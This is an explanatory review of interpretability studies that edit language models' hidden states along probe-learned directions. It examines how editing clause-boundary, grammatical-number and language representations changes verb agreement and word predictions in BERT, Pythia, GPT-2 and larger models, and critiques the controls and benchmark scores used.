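If "is" is correct and BERT gives it a probability of 0.46 and "are" 0.04, the error probability is 0.04 / (0.46 + 0.04) = 8%. This measure is more sensitive than accuracy because it can change even when BERT still prefers the same verb. But it ignores every other word. An edit that cut both probabilities to a tenth would leave the error probability at 8%, even though BERT would now give most of its probability to other words.

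### Results in BERT-base

Before any edit, BERT-base gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 95% of cases. Goldberg had measured 84% to 89% accuracy for agreement across relative clauses in a larger selection of Marvin and Linzen's sentences. Some of the difference may come from restricting the test to two very common verbs.

The "inside" edit raised the error probability in the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12), with the largest increase, 14 percentage points, in layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it in layers 5 and 6, but by 2 points at most, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to a lack of room for improvement, because BERT already encoded most of the blanks as outside the clause and the error probability was only 8% before the edit.

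They therefore looked separately at sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb. The "outside" edit lowered the error probability in these sentences by up to 16 points, with the largest drop in layer 6. It made the right verb the more likely one in up to 30% of them.

This follow-up is weaker evidence than it may seem. Every sentence in the group starts with an error probability above one half, so anything that made BERT less certain would tend to lower that probability. A random edit might produce part of the same drop, but the paper reports no random-subspace results for this group.

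Two observations count against a loss of certainty as the explanation for the main result, although the increase from 8% to 22% is also a move towards indifference. First, the "outside" edit did not raise the error probability in the same sentences, even though it also moves the hidden state a long way. With α = 4, it shifts a component that is already on the "outside" side by three times its size, compared with five times for a component that the "inside" edit flips. Second, neither edit had a significant effect on relative clauses without attractors, simple sentences such as "The officer ___ nice", or sentences such as "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice".

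The simple sentences also help rule out a direct effect on number. The "inside" edit gives all its components a fixed sign, so if some of its directions encoded plural, for example, it should push every sentence towards "are", including "The officer ___ nice". Instead, the effect depended on an attractor, as the second prediction requires. This isn't conclusive, because simple sentences are easier for BERT and a small push might not show there.

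### Why only the middle layers?

The first INLP probe classified words as inside or outside a relative clause with more than 90% accuracy in every layer after the embeddings, for all five clause types. But the edit had its predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. Ravfogel and colleagues take this as further evidence that a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

The contrast shows that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where an edit will work, but it is weaker evidence that BERT ignores clause boundaries in the other layers. An edit in layer 2, for example, leaves the hidden states of all the other words unchanged, and self-attention in the ten later layers can bring the correct boundary information back to the blank. An edit in the last layers may come too late because BERT has already determined the verb's number. Either would produce a null result even if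 BERT normally used boundary information.

The researchers also caution that their probes are linear, while most of the network's components are not. Later layers may transform the edited state in ways that a linear analysis cannot capture, or may use the property in a form that linear probes miss. A null result could therefore mean that BERT doesn't use the property, or that the edit failed to change it in a way BERT can use. A positive result has fewer explanations. If the predictions change in the expected direction, and only in the expected sentences, something in the edited subspace must affect the choice of verb. Controls are still needed to determine whether it is the clause boundary.

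### Transfer between clause types

The pattern was similar but the effects were smaller when the directions came from a different type of relative clause than the one in the test sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared across the five types and partly specific to each. The shared part makes it less likely that the probes relied only on a word like "that" or on one word order, since the reduced clauses have no "that" and the order of nouns and verbs varies across the types.

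The effect did not extend to every embedded clause. In "The bankers knew the officer ___ nice", the blank is inside a clause that is the object of "knew". If BERT marked all embedded clauses the same way, the "outside" edit should make the verb agree with "bankers". The edit had no significant effect, which suggests that BERT treats relative clauses separately, but this is a null result and the caveat above applies.

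In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) also found partial sharing in Pythia, a family of next-word models, at sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied seven constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as "who" does in "I know who the man liked". For each construction, they trained a single direction in the hidden state, then replaced a sentence's component along that direction with the component from a contrasting sentence.

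Boguraev and colleagues found that directions trained on some constructions changed predictions in others, far more than in two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. Relative clauses were among the more isolated constructions. Training on the other six transferred less to them, and their own direction transferred less widely than their high frequency would suggest. The study tested only one kind of relative clause and looked at the displaced phrase instead of the clause boundary. Its results fit the idea of partly shared grammar but do not replicate the transfer between clause types in BERT.

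### Other sizes of BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT-large and four smaller versions. The last column of the table gives eight directions as a share of each model's hidden-state dimensions.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in hidden state | Layers with the predicted effect | Share of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12–17 | 0.8% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 5–8 | 1.0% |
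| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4–5 | 1.6% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 | 1.6% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 | 3.1% |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none | 6.3% |

The predicted effect appeared around the middle of the network in every model except BERT-tiny. Edits in random subspaces changed the error probability more in BERT-medium, BERT-small and BERT-mini than in BERT-base, perhaps partly because eight directions make up a larger share of a smaller hidden state. In the layers listed, the relative-clause edit still changed the error probability more than the random edits did.

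The error probabilities of BERT-mini and BERT-tiny were close to one half with or without an edit. These models could barely choose the right verb, so editing them provides little evidence about how they use grammar in this task.

### What the random subspaces rule out

For the random control, the researchers applied the same edit to BERT using ten random subspaces, with random vectors in place of the INLP directions. In BERT-base, the error probability sometimes changed very slightly, but the pattern did not match any of the three predictions.

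Using ten subspaces is a strength because a single random baseline can mislead. On a language inference task, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that keeping as few as three random dimensions could preserve a model's full performance or reduce it drastically, depending on which dimensions were drawn.

Still, eight random directions are a weak baseline. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed between 12 and 45 random directions from BERT's hidden states. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94.12% before removal and stayed at or above 93.71% afterward.

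The random edits were probably also smaller than the relative-clause edits. AlterRep moves each component in proportion to its size, and a random eight-dimensional subspace holds on average about 8/768, or 1%, of a hidden state's squared length. Directions that probes learn may hold more. In five sets of text representations, *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) found that a learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. The AlterRep paper does not report these figures for its subspaces. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that its own random control has the same problem, because edits with the same number of dimensions can change the hidden state by different amounts.

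In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added vectors to the hidden states of Qwen3-14B to make it less likely to go along with a user's false claims. They scaled each vector to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Random directions produced 26.5% of the chosen vector's effect on average, while directions that overlapped modestly with the chosen vector (a cosine of about 0.3) produced 73%. Random directions almost never overlap that much in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a random control doesn't test these alternatives.

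The results with random subspaces in the AlterRep study rule out the idea that flipping any eight components would disturb agreement. They do not show that INLP found the one subspace BERT uses for clause boundaries, or that an equally large edit elsewhere would have had no effect. The sentences without attractors are a better control for the size of the edit, because they receive the same kind of edit along the same directions.

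### What a 14-point effect leaves unexplained

Even in the most sensitive layer, BERT still gave the right verb an average of 78% of the probability shared between "is" and "are". This average could reflect a small shift in most sentences or a complete reversal in a few. For instance, the wrong verb's average share would rise by 14 points if its share went from 8% to 100% in about 15% of sentences and stayed the same in the rest.

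The average over all five clause types could also hide differences between them. If the edit worked only on the two types of object relative, where grammar clearly predicts an error, a 14-point average would mean a 35-point rise in those two. That would support the claim that BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar prescribes. If the edit worked equally well on subject and passive relatives, the claim would be weaker, because BERT would seem to be following the cruder rule about nouns inside the clause.

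Stronger edits and larger subspaces do not solve the problem, because they gave similar trends apart from side effects in control sentences. With larger subspaces, these side effects appeared only at the embedding layer. The hidden state at the blank there reflects only the mask token and its position, so information about the clause cannot have caused them.

The rest of the sentence also contradicts the edit. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the clause already has a verb, "love", and "happy" has to attach to something. Both words are in BERT's input, and their hidden states are unedited.

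BERT may also have ways of choosing the verb that do not involve clause boundaries. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, a much smaller next-word model, and found two pathways. One detects the number of the main subject and promotes all matching verb forms. The other uses features that detect the boundary of a clause or prepositional phrase to carry the subject's number to the end of that phrase. An edit to boundary information would interfere only with the second. The circuit they inspected reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task, so there may be other pathways, and BERT may work differently. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) found that when an attractor is present, BERT's agreement also depends partly on the particular words in the sentence.

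Hao and Linzen, who obtained much larger effects by editing subject number, argue that effects are weaker when the linear encoding influences the model but its behaviour ultimately depends on other representations, possibly nonlinear ones. This is a plausible explanation of the 14 points if the edit changed everything BERT encodes linearly about the clause boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test that with probes trained on separate data, so the effect could equally well be small because the edit changed only some of this information.

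## When does a linear edit reverse a model's behaviour?

Editing BERT's representation of clause boundaries made it less certain about the verb, but it still gave the correct form most of the probability. Editing its representation of the subject's number had a larger effect, turning most of its correct verbs into incorrect ones. A similar edit has since done the same in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Comparing these studies helps explain why some linear edits reverse a model's behaviour while others change it only slightly.

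### Subject number in BERT

Hao and Linzen trained INLP probes to tell singular subjects from plural ones, using BERT-base's hidden states at the position of the main subject. They took their sentences from the AlterRep study, so a relative clause always comes between the subject and the masked verb. BERT had to choose between "is" and "are". Hao and Linzen tested a local edit, which changes only the subject's hidden state, and a global edit, which changes the hidden states at every position.

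Erasing subject number would reduce BERT's accuracy at choosing the correct verb to about 50%, so only a fall well below that shows a reversal. At layer 8, the global edit reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while the local edit reduced it only to 57.5%.

These figures come from the strongest setting that Hao and Linzen tried. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. They also got similar results on 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting weights, so the reversal is not specific to one training run.

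The 57.5% figure is probably an average over two groups of sentences that responded to the edit in completely different ways, although at first it looks like erasure.

### Redundant cues

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows the number of the main subject. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the embedded verb "admires" shows it too. Hao and Linzen call such a verb a redundant cue.

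In sentences without a redundant cue, both the local and the global edit brought accuracy close to zero at any layer from the embeddings to layer 6, so editing the subject alone was enough. In sentences with a redundant cue, the local edit had no effect. If about five-eighths of the test sentences had a redundant cue, and accuracy stayed at 92% on those but fell to 0% on the rest, it would average 57.5%.

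Editing the subject and the embedded verb together also made no difference, which suggests that BERT isn't just getting the right number from "admires". Hao and Linzen conclude that a redundant cue causes BERT to spread information about the subject's number over several positions.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that BERT encodes number along orthogonal directions for nouns and verbs. Editing the position of "admires" with directions learned from subjects might therefore leave the verb's number unchanged. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the global edit also used directions learned from subjects and still reversed most answers. The same paper found that BERT passes number from noun to verb indirectly, through the tokens in between, which fits Hao and Linzen's account.

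In either case, the failure of the local edit does not show that BERT ignores the number of "author", because the rest of the sentence may contain enough information to choose the verb without it.

### The null result in the last layers

In layers 10 to 12, neither the local nor the global edit had any effect. The local edit could not have had one at layer 12, because no self-attention remains after the last layer to carry a change from the subject's position to the masked verb. This does not explain why the global edit failed, since it also changed the hidden state at the masked verb.

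Hao and Linzen suspected that they had trained their probes on hidden states from the wrong position. They trained new probes on hidden states at the main verb and edited only the hidden state at the masked verb. At layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%.

Orthogonal encodings of noun and verb number would explain the difference, because the original probes could then work well on subjects but be useless for editing the verb. A researcher who stopped after the first attempt might have wrongly concluded that BERT's last layers don't use a linear encoding of number.

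Hardly any computation remains between layer 12 and the word scores, so the new directions there may encode the choice of "is" or "are" more than the number of the subject. The reversals in layers 0 to 6 are better evidence about subject number, because BERT still had to carry the edited number to the verb and convert it into a verb form.

### Side effects on other words

An edit strong enough to reverse the verb might also damage BERT's other predictions. Hao and Linzen tested this by applying the edit to what they call number-neutral words, meaning all words except nouns and verbs, and measuring perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower values are better. The edit did not raise perplexity, whereas the same edit in random eight-dimensional subspaces raised it by a factor of 52.8 on average.

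Hao and Linzen take this as evidence that the subspace encodes number selectively. As in the AlterRep study, though, the random edits may have differed in size from the real one. The hidden state of a word like "happy" may have only a very small component along the number directions, so the edit would barely change it, whereas a random subspace will usually contain some of what the state encodes. The test shows that the edit is safe for these words, but not that a change along the number directions as large as the random edits would be. It also leaves out nouns and verbs, where side effects on properties such as tense or meaning seem most likely.

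### The route from subject to verb

Information in a next-word model flows only from left to right, which makes its route easier to follow. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model. The main test sentences begin with phrases like "The key to the cabinet", and the model predicts the verb from the last token.

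Self-attention uses several parallel units called heads, which copy information between positions. Yao and colleagues found that one head late in the network carries most of the information about the subject's grammatical number to the last token, along a single direction. Before the edit, the right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. When they replaced the head's component along that direction with the component from a matching sentence whose subject had the other number, the wrong verb became about 4.5 times as likely as the right one. Replacing the head's other 255 dimensions in the same way changed almost nothing.

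Changing the subject itself would have made the wrong verb about 32 times as likely, so this head is not the only component that carries number information. A second, weaker head carries some, as do neurons at the preposition.

The timing of this transfer limits where an edit can work. An edit to the last token comes too early if the head has not yet delivered the number, because the head will then add the original value. Once the transfer has happened, it is too late to edit the subject. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained a separate one-dimensional edit for each layer and position in sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is". The edits worked on early words in the early layers, middle words in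 the middle layers, and the last word in the late layers. Edits trained in one language also changed agreement in others, especially those with similar grammar.

The route also depends on the sentence. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to follow number through Pythia-70m. When the subject is the last word before the verb, like "dog" in "The man that the dog", the model does not need to move the subject's number to another token. Over longer distances, they found two routes, one straight from the subject to the last token and one through the token immediately after the subject. When a long relative clause followed a plural subject, a feature that promotes plural verbs appeared on every token of the clause.

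If a researcher edits the subject's hidden state before the model copies the subject's grammatical number to other positions, the copies will have the new value too. A later edit to one position leaves the other copies unchanged. A redundant cue is harder to deal with because it is an independent source of the same information from the start.

### Is singular the opposite of plural?

Reversing a sign makes sense if singular and plural lie on opposite sides of a boundary, but Solinsky and Pakhomov's results suggest that they may not always. In the embedding layers of Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, they found many features that mark plural nouns and affect the verb, but only one that marks singular nouns. They propose that these models mark plural explicitly and treat singular as the default.

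They tested this by giving a feature on the subject noun the value it has in a matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number, then calculating how much of the difference in verb preference between the two sentences this explained. For the strongest feature in Pythia-70m, in sentences with a relative clause, removing the plural value explained 64% of the difference and adding it explained 21%. In Gemma, the figures were 56% and 26%. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 46% for removing the plural value and 69% for adding it. The autoencoders may exaggerate the greater effect of removal, since their training discourages negative feature values.

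The boundary would also miss the origin if the encoding were asymmetric. If singular subjects have a component of zero along some direction, reversing the component's sign doesn't change them, so the edit can make plural subjects singular but not the reverse. This problem cannot have been serious in BERT, at least in the early layers. Hao and Linzen found accuracy close to zero there, which would not have happened if the edit had worked in only one direction.

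### One axis in six models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, avoids the problem by reflecting hidden states across a hyperplane through their mean. The study edits a single direction at the last token in six next-word models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 32B.

Schiffman does not find this direction with a probe. The method looks for a direction along which hidden states vary and to which the model's choice of verb is sensitive. It starts from a score for plural verbs:

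f = (logit of "are" + logit of "were") − (logit of "is" + logit of "was").

The axis then takes four steps to compute:

1. Run a set of prompts through the model, record the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtract the mean. Call the results h₁ to h_N.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of f, a vector that gives the change in f per unit of a small change in each number of the hidden state. Call these g₁ to g_N.
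3. Build a table of all the products hᵢ·gⱼ, and use singular value decomposition to find the set of weights u₁ to u_N, one for each hidden state, that captures as much of the table as possible.
4. Add up the centred hidden states with these weights, Σ uᵢhᵢ, and scale the sum to length 1. The result is the axis q.

When the gradient g is the same for every prompt, the axis is proportional to the covariance matrix of the hidden states multiplied by g. For example, three uncorrelated dimensions might have variances of 100, 4 and 0, with g = (0, 1, 5). Multiplying each variance by the matching component of g gives (0, 4, 0), so the axis is the second dimension. The first dimension drops out because it has no effect on the verb, even though it varies most, and the third drops out because it never varies, even though it would have the largest effect.

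With μ for the mean hidden state, the edit is

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·q]q.

This is the centred form of the mirror image, with one direction and α = 1. The elaborate search for q may not matter much for agreement, since q was close to the difference between the average plural and singular states (absolute cosine 0.92).

Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher value of f than a prompt with a singular subject. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is complete reversal. For each model, the table gives the layer where flipping the axis had the largest effect.

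| Model | Layer edited | Before the edit | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

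For example, flipping the axis after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

The scores after removal are below 0.5, the score a model should get without any information about number. Every prompt contains an attractor with the opposite number to the subject, and without the axis the model probably makes the verb agree with the attractor instead. Removing the axis therefore achieves much of the reversal in this test, and flipping it adds the rest. Prompts without an attractor would show more clearly what the flip does by itself.

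Editing early layers had little effect in any of the models. This is expected, because the edit changes only the last token, and information about the subject's number reaches that token only in later layers. The successful edits are therefore close to the output, where the axis might encode little more than a preference for "are" and "were".

Free generation provides some evidence against that narrow reading. Schiffman let the models continue a text and, whenever "is", "are", "was" and "were" together had enough probability, applied an edit just strong enough to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". Llama-3.1 wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides", although "has" and "have" are not in the score that defines the axis. These are selected passages, so they show that the edit can affect other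 verbs but not how often it does.

Flipping a single axis does not reverse a model's behaviour on every task. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to work out which name appeared only once. Flipping the leading axis at the last token partly reversed the answer in GPT-2 Small and did not reverse it in the other five models. Flipping a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions reversed it in all six. But removing that subspace left the models' answers largely intact, so they must have had another way to find the name. An edit can therefore reverse a behaviour without changing everything that supports it, apparently because a strong wrong signal in one subspace can outweigh correct information elsewhere.

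### Changing the language of a word

*Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald, 2023) uses AlterRep to edit the representation of a word's language in multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, two masked models that each cover at least 100 languages. Given "I ate a ___", these models normally predict an English word such as "cherry". The paper tests whether an edit towards Spanish raises the probability of Spanish words, and of "cereza" ("cherry") in particular.

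They trained probes to tell English tokens from Spanish, Finnish, Hindi or Korean ones and edited the last-layer hidden state at the masked position, with α = 3. They used only four directions. Reducing the probes' accuracy to chance in XLM-R took about 32, but removing that many made the model produce gibberish. Using four therefore left some information about language in the nullspace. In a second experiment, they trained the probes on artificial sentences that mixed two languages, and used 16 directions.

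The table shows how often an edit towards a language raised the probability of words in that language when the sentence was in a different language.

| Probe training text | Model | Correct word in the new language | Random word in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language per sentence | mBERT | 98% | 98% |
| One language per sentence | XLM-R | 92% | 92% |
| Mixed sentences | mBERT | 98% | 98% |
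| Mixed sentences | XLM-R | 95% | 86% |

With the probes from the first experiment, the original word became less likely in 98% of cases in mBERT and 99% in XLM-R. In some settings, the new language's words became more likely than those of the original language. The probability of words from a third language changed little on average, although it fell in 66% of cases in mBERT.

Srinivasan and colleagues found no sign that the edit favoured translations over other words in the new language. XLM-R with mixed sentences is a possible exception, but the percentages measure only how often a word became more likely, not by how much. For the sentence "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a ___", the top predictions before the edit included "house", "room" and "bed". After an edit towards Spanish, they included "la", "son", "del" and "más", common Spanish words that make no sense there.

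The choice of layer may explain this. By the last layer, the model has probably already selected particular English words, and no later layer remains to convert them into their Spanish equivalents. An edit in a middle layer might produce real translations, but the study did not test one. Increasing α didn't help either. It kept lowering the probability of words in the original language but produced smaller and smaller gains for words in the new one, and in XLM-R the correct word sometimes became less likely again.

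### What does a weak effect mean?

Earlier studies found much smaller effects, including the 14-point rise in errors from editing clause boundaries. Hao and Linzen take this as a sign that the linear encoding is only a relatively small part of how the model represents the property. Their study uses the same sentences, model and main settings as the AlterRep study, but the two differ in ways unrelated to how linear the encoding is.

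The most important difference is how directly the edited property determines the model's output. Subject number determines the choice between "is" and "are", while a clause boundary only helps to identify the subject, which BERT may be able to do in other ways. Even a perfect edit of the boundary might therefore leave many verbs unchanged. The language edit supports this explanation, because language directly determines which words are suitable. That edit used four directions at one position and left part of the linear encoding untouched, but it still moved almost every word in the expected direction.

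The position of the edit could matter as much. Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the masked verb, so the hidden states of all the other words still encoded the clause boundary. Hao and Linzen's local edit failed in sentences with a redundant cue, although their global edit shows that BERT was using a linear encoding of number. If they had tested only the local edit, they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from its effect size.

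The directions may also have been learned from words in the wrong positions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes on words throughout the sentence and then applied them to the masked verb. This resembles the mismatch that made the number edit fail in layers 10 to 12. Using more directions did not strengthen the clause-boundary effect, but INLP may still have missed an encoding at the masked verb, because the extra directions came from the same training words and would not necessarily correct a mismatch of position.

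Hao and Linzen acknowledge that when an edit fails, BERT may still use a linear encoding that INLP cannot detect. The same caution should apply when an edit has a weak effect. Their explanation could still be right for clause boundaries. A fairer test would train the boundary probes at the verb, edit every position, and use only object relatives, where the grammar clearly predicts an error. If the effect remained small, a nonlinear encoding would become a more plausible explanation, though BERT's other ways of finding the subject could still account for it.

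## How completely does the edit transform the property?

A weak effect on the verb may mean that the edit changed the property only partly. AlterRep's guarantee covers only the probes that supplied its directions, so checking what an edited state encodes requires a classifier not used in the edit. Canby and colleagues built a benchmark that uses such classifiers. In BERT's last layer, their independent probes detected the intended grammatical number in practically every state AlterRep edited, although the edit also disturbed information about another noun. AlterRep did worse in the other models they tested.

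### Validation probes

The benchmark uses subject-verb agreement in sentences from Wikipedia, similar to "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit targets the number of the subject, "boy". It should not change a second property, the number of the noun just before the verb when that noun is not the subject, as with "keys".

Canby and colleagues started with a corpus of more than a million sentences that Linzen and colleagues published in 2016, and kept the sentences for which BERT's vocabulary contains both forms of the verb. They trained the probes used to make the edits on 40% of these sentences, trained validation probes on another 40%, and tested the edits on the remaining 20%. All the probes take as input the hidden state at the masked verb, which is also the state the edits change.

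A validation probe takes a hidden state and estimates the probability of each value of a property. It must distinguish the subject's number from the bystander noun's, which is difficult if plural subjects tend to occur near other plural nouns. A probe for the subject could then rely partly on the other noun, and a change in one property would look like a change in both. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on the largest subset of sentences in which the two properties were independent and each value kept its original frequency. They left the correlations in the data for the editing probes because researchers can't always remove them in practice.

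The validation probe was always the most accurate of the linear and nonlinear probes tried, and in every case this was a small nonlinear network. In BERT's last layer, these networks identified the subject's grammatical number with 99.4% accuracy and the bystander's with 88.4%.

### From probabilities to scores

The scores use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when each is completely certain of a different value.

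Completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities after the edit with ideal ones. For a counterfactual edit, the ideal is a probability of 1 for the new value:

completeness = 1 − distance(after, ideal).

Suppose an edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the validation probe then assigns a probability of 0.92 to plural and 0.08 to singular. The distance from the ideal is (0.08 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.08, so completeness is 0.92. For a counterfactual edit, completeness always equals the probability that the probe assigns to the new value.

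Selectivity compares the bystander's probabilities before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − distance(before, after) / m.

Here m is the largest distance that any edit could produce from the same starting point. Suppose the probe for "keys" assigns plural a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.72 afterwards, a distance of 0.18. The largest possible distance is 0.90, which would result if the edit moved all the probability to singular. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.80.

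Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

2 × 0.92 × 0.80 / (0.92 + 0.80) = 0.856.

For a whole test set, Canby and colleagues average completeness and selectivity over the sentences first and then combine the averages.

They chose the harmonic mean because it penalises edits that score well on only one measure. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity. If the probe already gave plural a probability of 0.03, the edit's completeness would be 0.03. The ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.515, but the harmonic mean is only 0.058.

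Erasure has a different ideal, in which every value is equally likely. With k possible values, the formula is

completeness = 1 − k / (k − 1) × distance(after, equal probabilities).

The extra factor makes full certainty about any one value score zero. For a property with two values, the factor is 2. If erasure leaves the probability of plural at 0.30, the distance from equal probabilities is 0.20, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

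### Scores in BERT's last layer

The table compares AlterRep with two linear erasure methods, INLP and RLACE, and three gradient edits. RLACE looks for the smallest subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the property. Gradient edits change the hidden state until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value, and ε limits how much each number in the hidden state can change. Each row uses the setting with the highest reliability.

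| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 | α = 0.1 |
| FGSM | gradient, counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 | ε = 0.112 |
| AutoAttack | gradient, counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 | ε = 0.112 |
| PGD | gradient, counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 | ε = 0.112 |
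| INLP | linear, erasure | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 | 8 directions |
| RLACE | linear, erasure | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 | 33 directions |

AlterRep clearly performs best here. The gradient edits can also reach full completeness with a larger ε, but they then disturb the bystander even more, and none of them exceeds a reliability of 0.552. All standard errors are below 0.002, so chance differences between test sentences cannot explain gaps this large.

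Even AlterRep moved the bystander's probabilities by an average of 28% of the maximum possible shift. Using it to change the subject's number also changes some of what BERT encodes about the attractor, which could itself affect the verb.

Canby and colleagues found that increasing α, ε or the number of erased directions generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. They also found that the most complete and reliable edits had the largest and most consistent effects on agreement accuracy. This is some evidence that the validation probes measure something the model uses. The evidence is weaker in the last layer, where a probe at the mask may be detecting BERT's choice of verb form, in which case completeness would correlate with changes in behaviour almost automatically.

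### An edit strength of 0.1

The best edit strength for AlterRep in this benchmark was one-fortieth of the α = 4 that Ravfogel and colleagues used for relative clauses. This is partly because of the scoring. Once completeness reaches 1, a stronger edit can only reduce selectivity, so weak edits tend to get higher reliability scores. The selectivity of 0.716 is therefore weak evidence of how selective AlterRep is at the strengths used in the behavioural experiments, where the side effects were probably larger.

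It is still surprising that such a weak edit transformed the property completely. If the weight vectors have length 1, AlterRep with α = 0.1 shrinks every rowspace component to a tenth of its original size, which puts the edited state very close to the erased one. The validation probes' predictions on erased states were far from neutral, yet this small change from the erased state made them predict the intended value with certainty.

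A very steep probe could behave this way. Suppose its log-odds for plural were about 100 for ordinary plural states and −100 for singular ones, and shrank in proportion to the rowspace part. After an edit with α = 0.1, the log-odds would be about 10 or −10, and the probe would still give the intended value a probability above 0.9999.

Alternatively, the weight vectors may have been longer than 1. If w has length L, the term (w·h)w in AlterRep's formula is L² times too large. A length of 6.3 would make it about 40 times too large, so α = 0.1 would have the effect of α = 4. Measuring the distance between the original and edited states would show which explanation is right. That distance would also be more useful than α for comparing studies.

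The formula that Canby and colleagues print for AlterRep also has an error. It multiplies each score by the hidden state h instead of the weight vector w. Taken literally, the edit towards plural would be

h⁺ = h_N + α (Σ |wᵢ·h|) h.

Any probe wⱼ's score on this state is its old score times a positive number, so a state that every probe classified as singular would stay singular. Such an edit could hardly achieve a completeness of 1.000 when a large share of cases, perhaps about half, require changing singular to plural. The mistake is therefore probably in the printed formula, not the code.

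An early version of the paper also lists AlterRep's selectivity as 0.784. With a completeness of 1, that would make reliability 0.879, but the same row lists 0.835. A later table lists selectivity as 0.716, which is consistent with a reliability of 0.835.

### Earlier layers and other models

In BERT, AlterRep was more reliable than gradient edits in layers 10 to 12 but less reliable in layers 1 to 9. Canby and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode properties more linearly in later layers, which would let a linear edit capture more of the subject's number. They also suggest that linear probes are less flexible and so less likely to memorise accidental associations in their training data, which could explain why AlterRep disturbed the bystander less than the gradient edits did.

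Canby and colleagues originally studied only BERT, but the version they published in December 2025 adds GPT-2 and three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. AlterRep's reliability in these four models ranged from 0.427 to 0.717, and gradient edits scored higher in all of them. In the three Pythia models, even INLP erasure was more reliable than AlterRep. In the published version, they conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones, whereas they had earlier suggested that linear methods might be preferable.

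This counts against the explanation by linearity. If last layers were generally linear enough to favour AlterRep, it should have performed best in GPT-2 and Pythia too. These models compute word scores from the last hidden state with a linear map, so the choice between two verb forms should be at least as linear there as in BERT. The cause may be more specific to BERT, such as its training on masked words or its use of context on both sides.

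The type of validation probe also had some influence. With linear validation probes, the methods ranked in much the same order in each layer, but AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers was smaller, and its selectivity fell in the last layer. Canby and colleagues had expected this because a nonlinear probe, unlike a linear one, can use information that a linear edit leaves intact.

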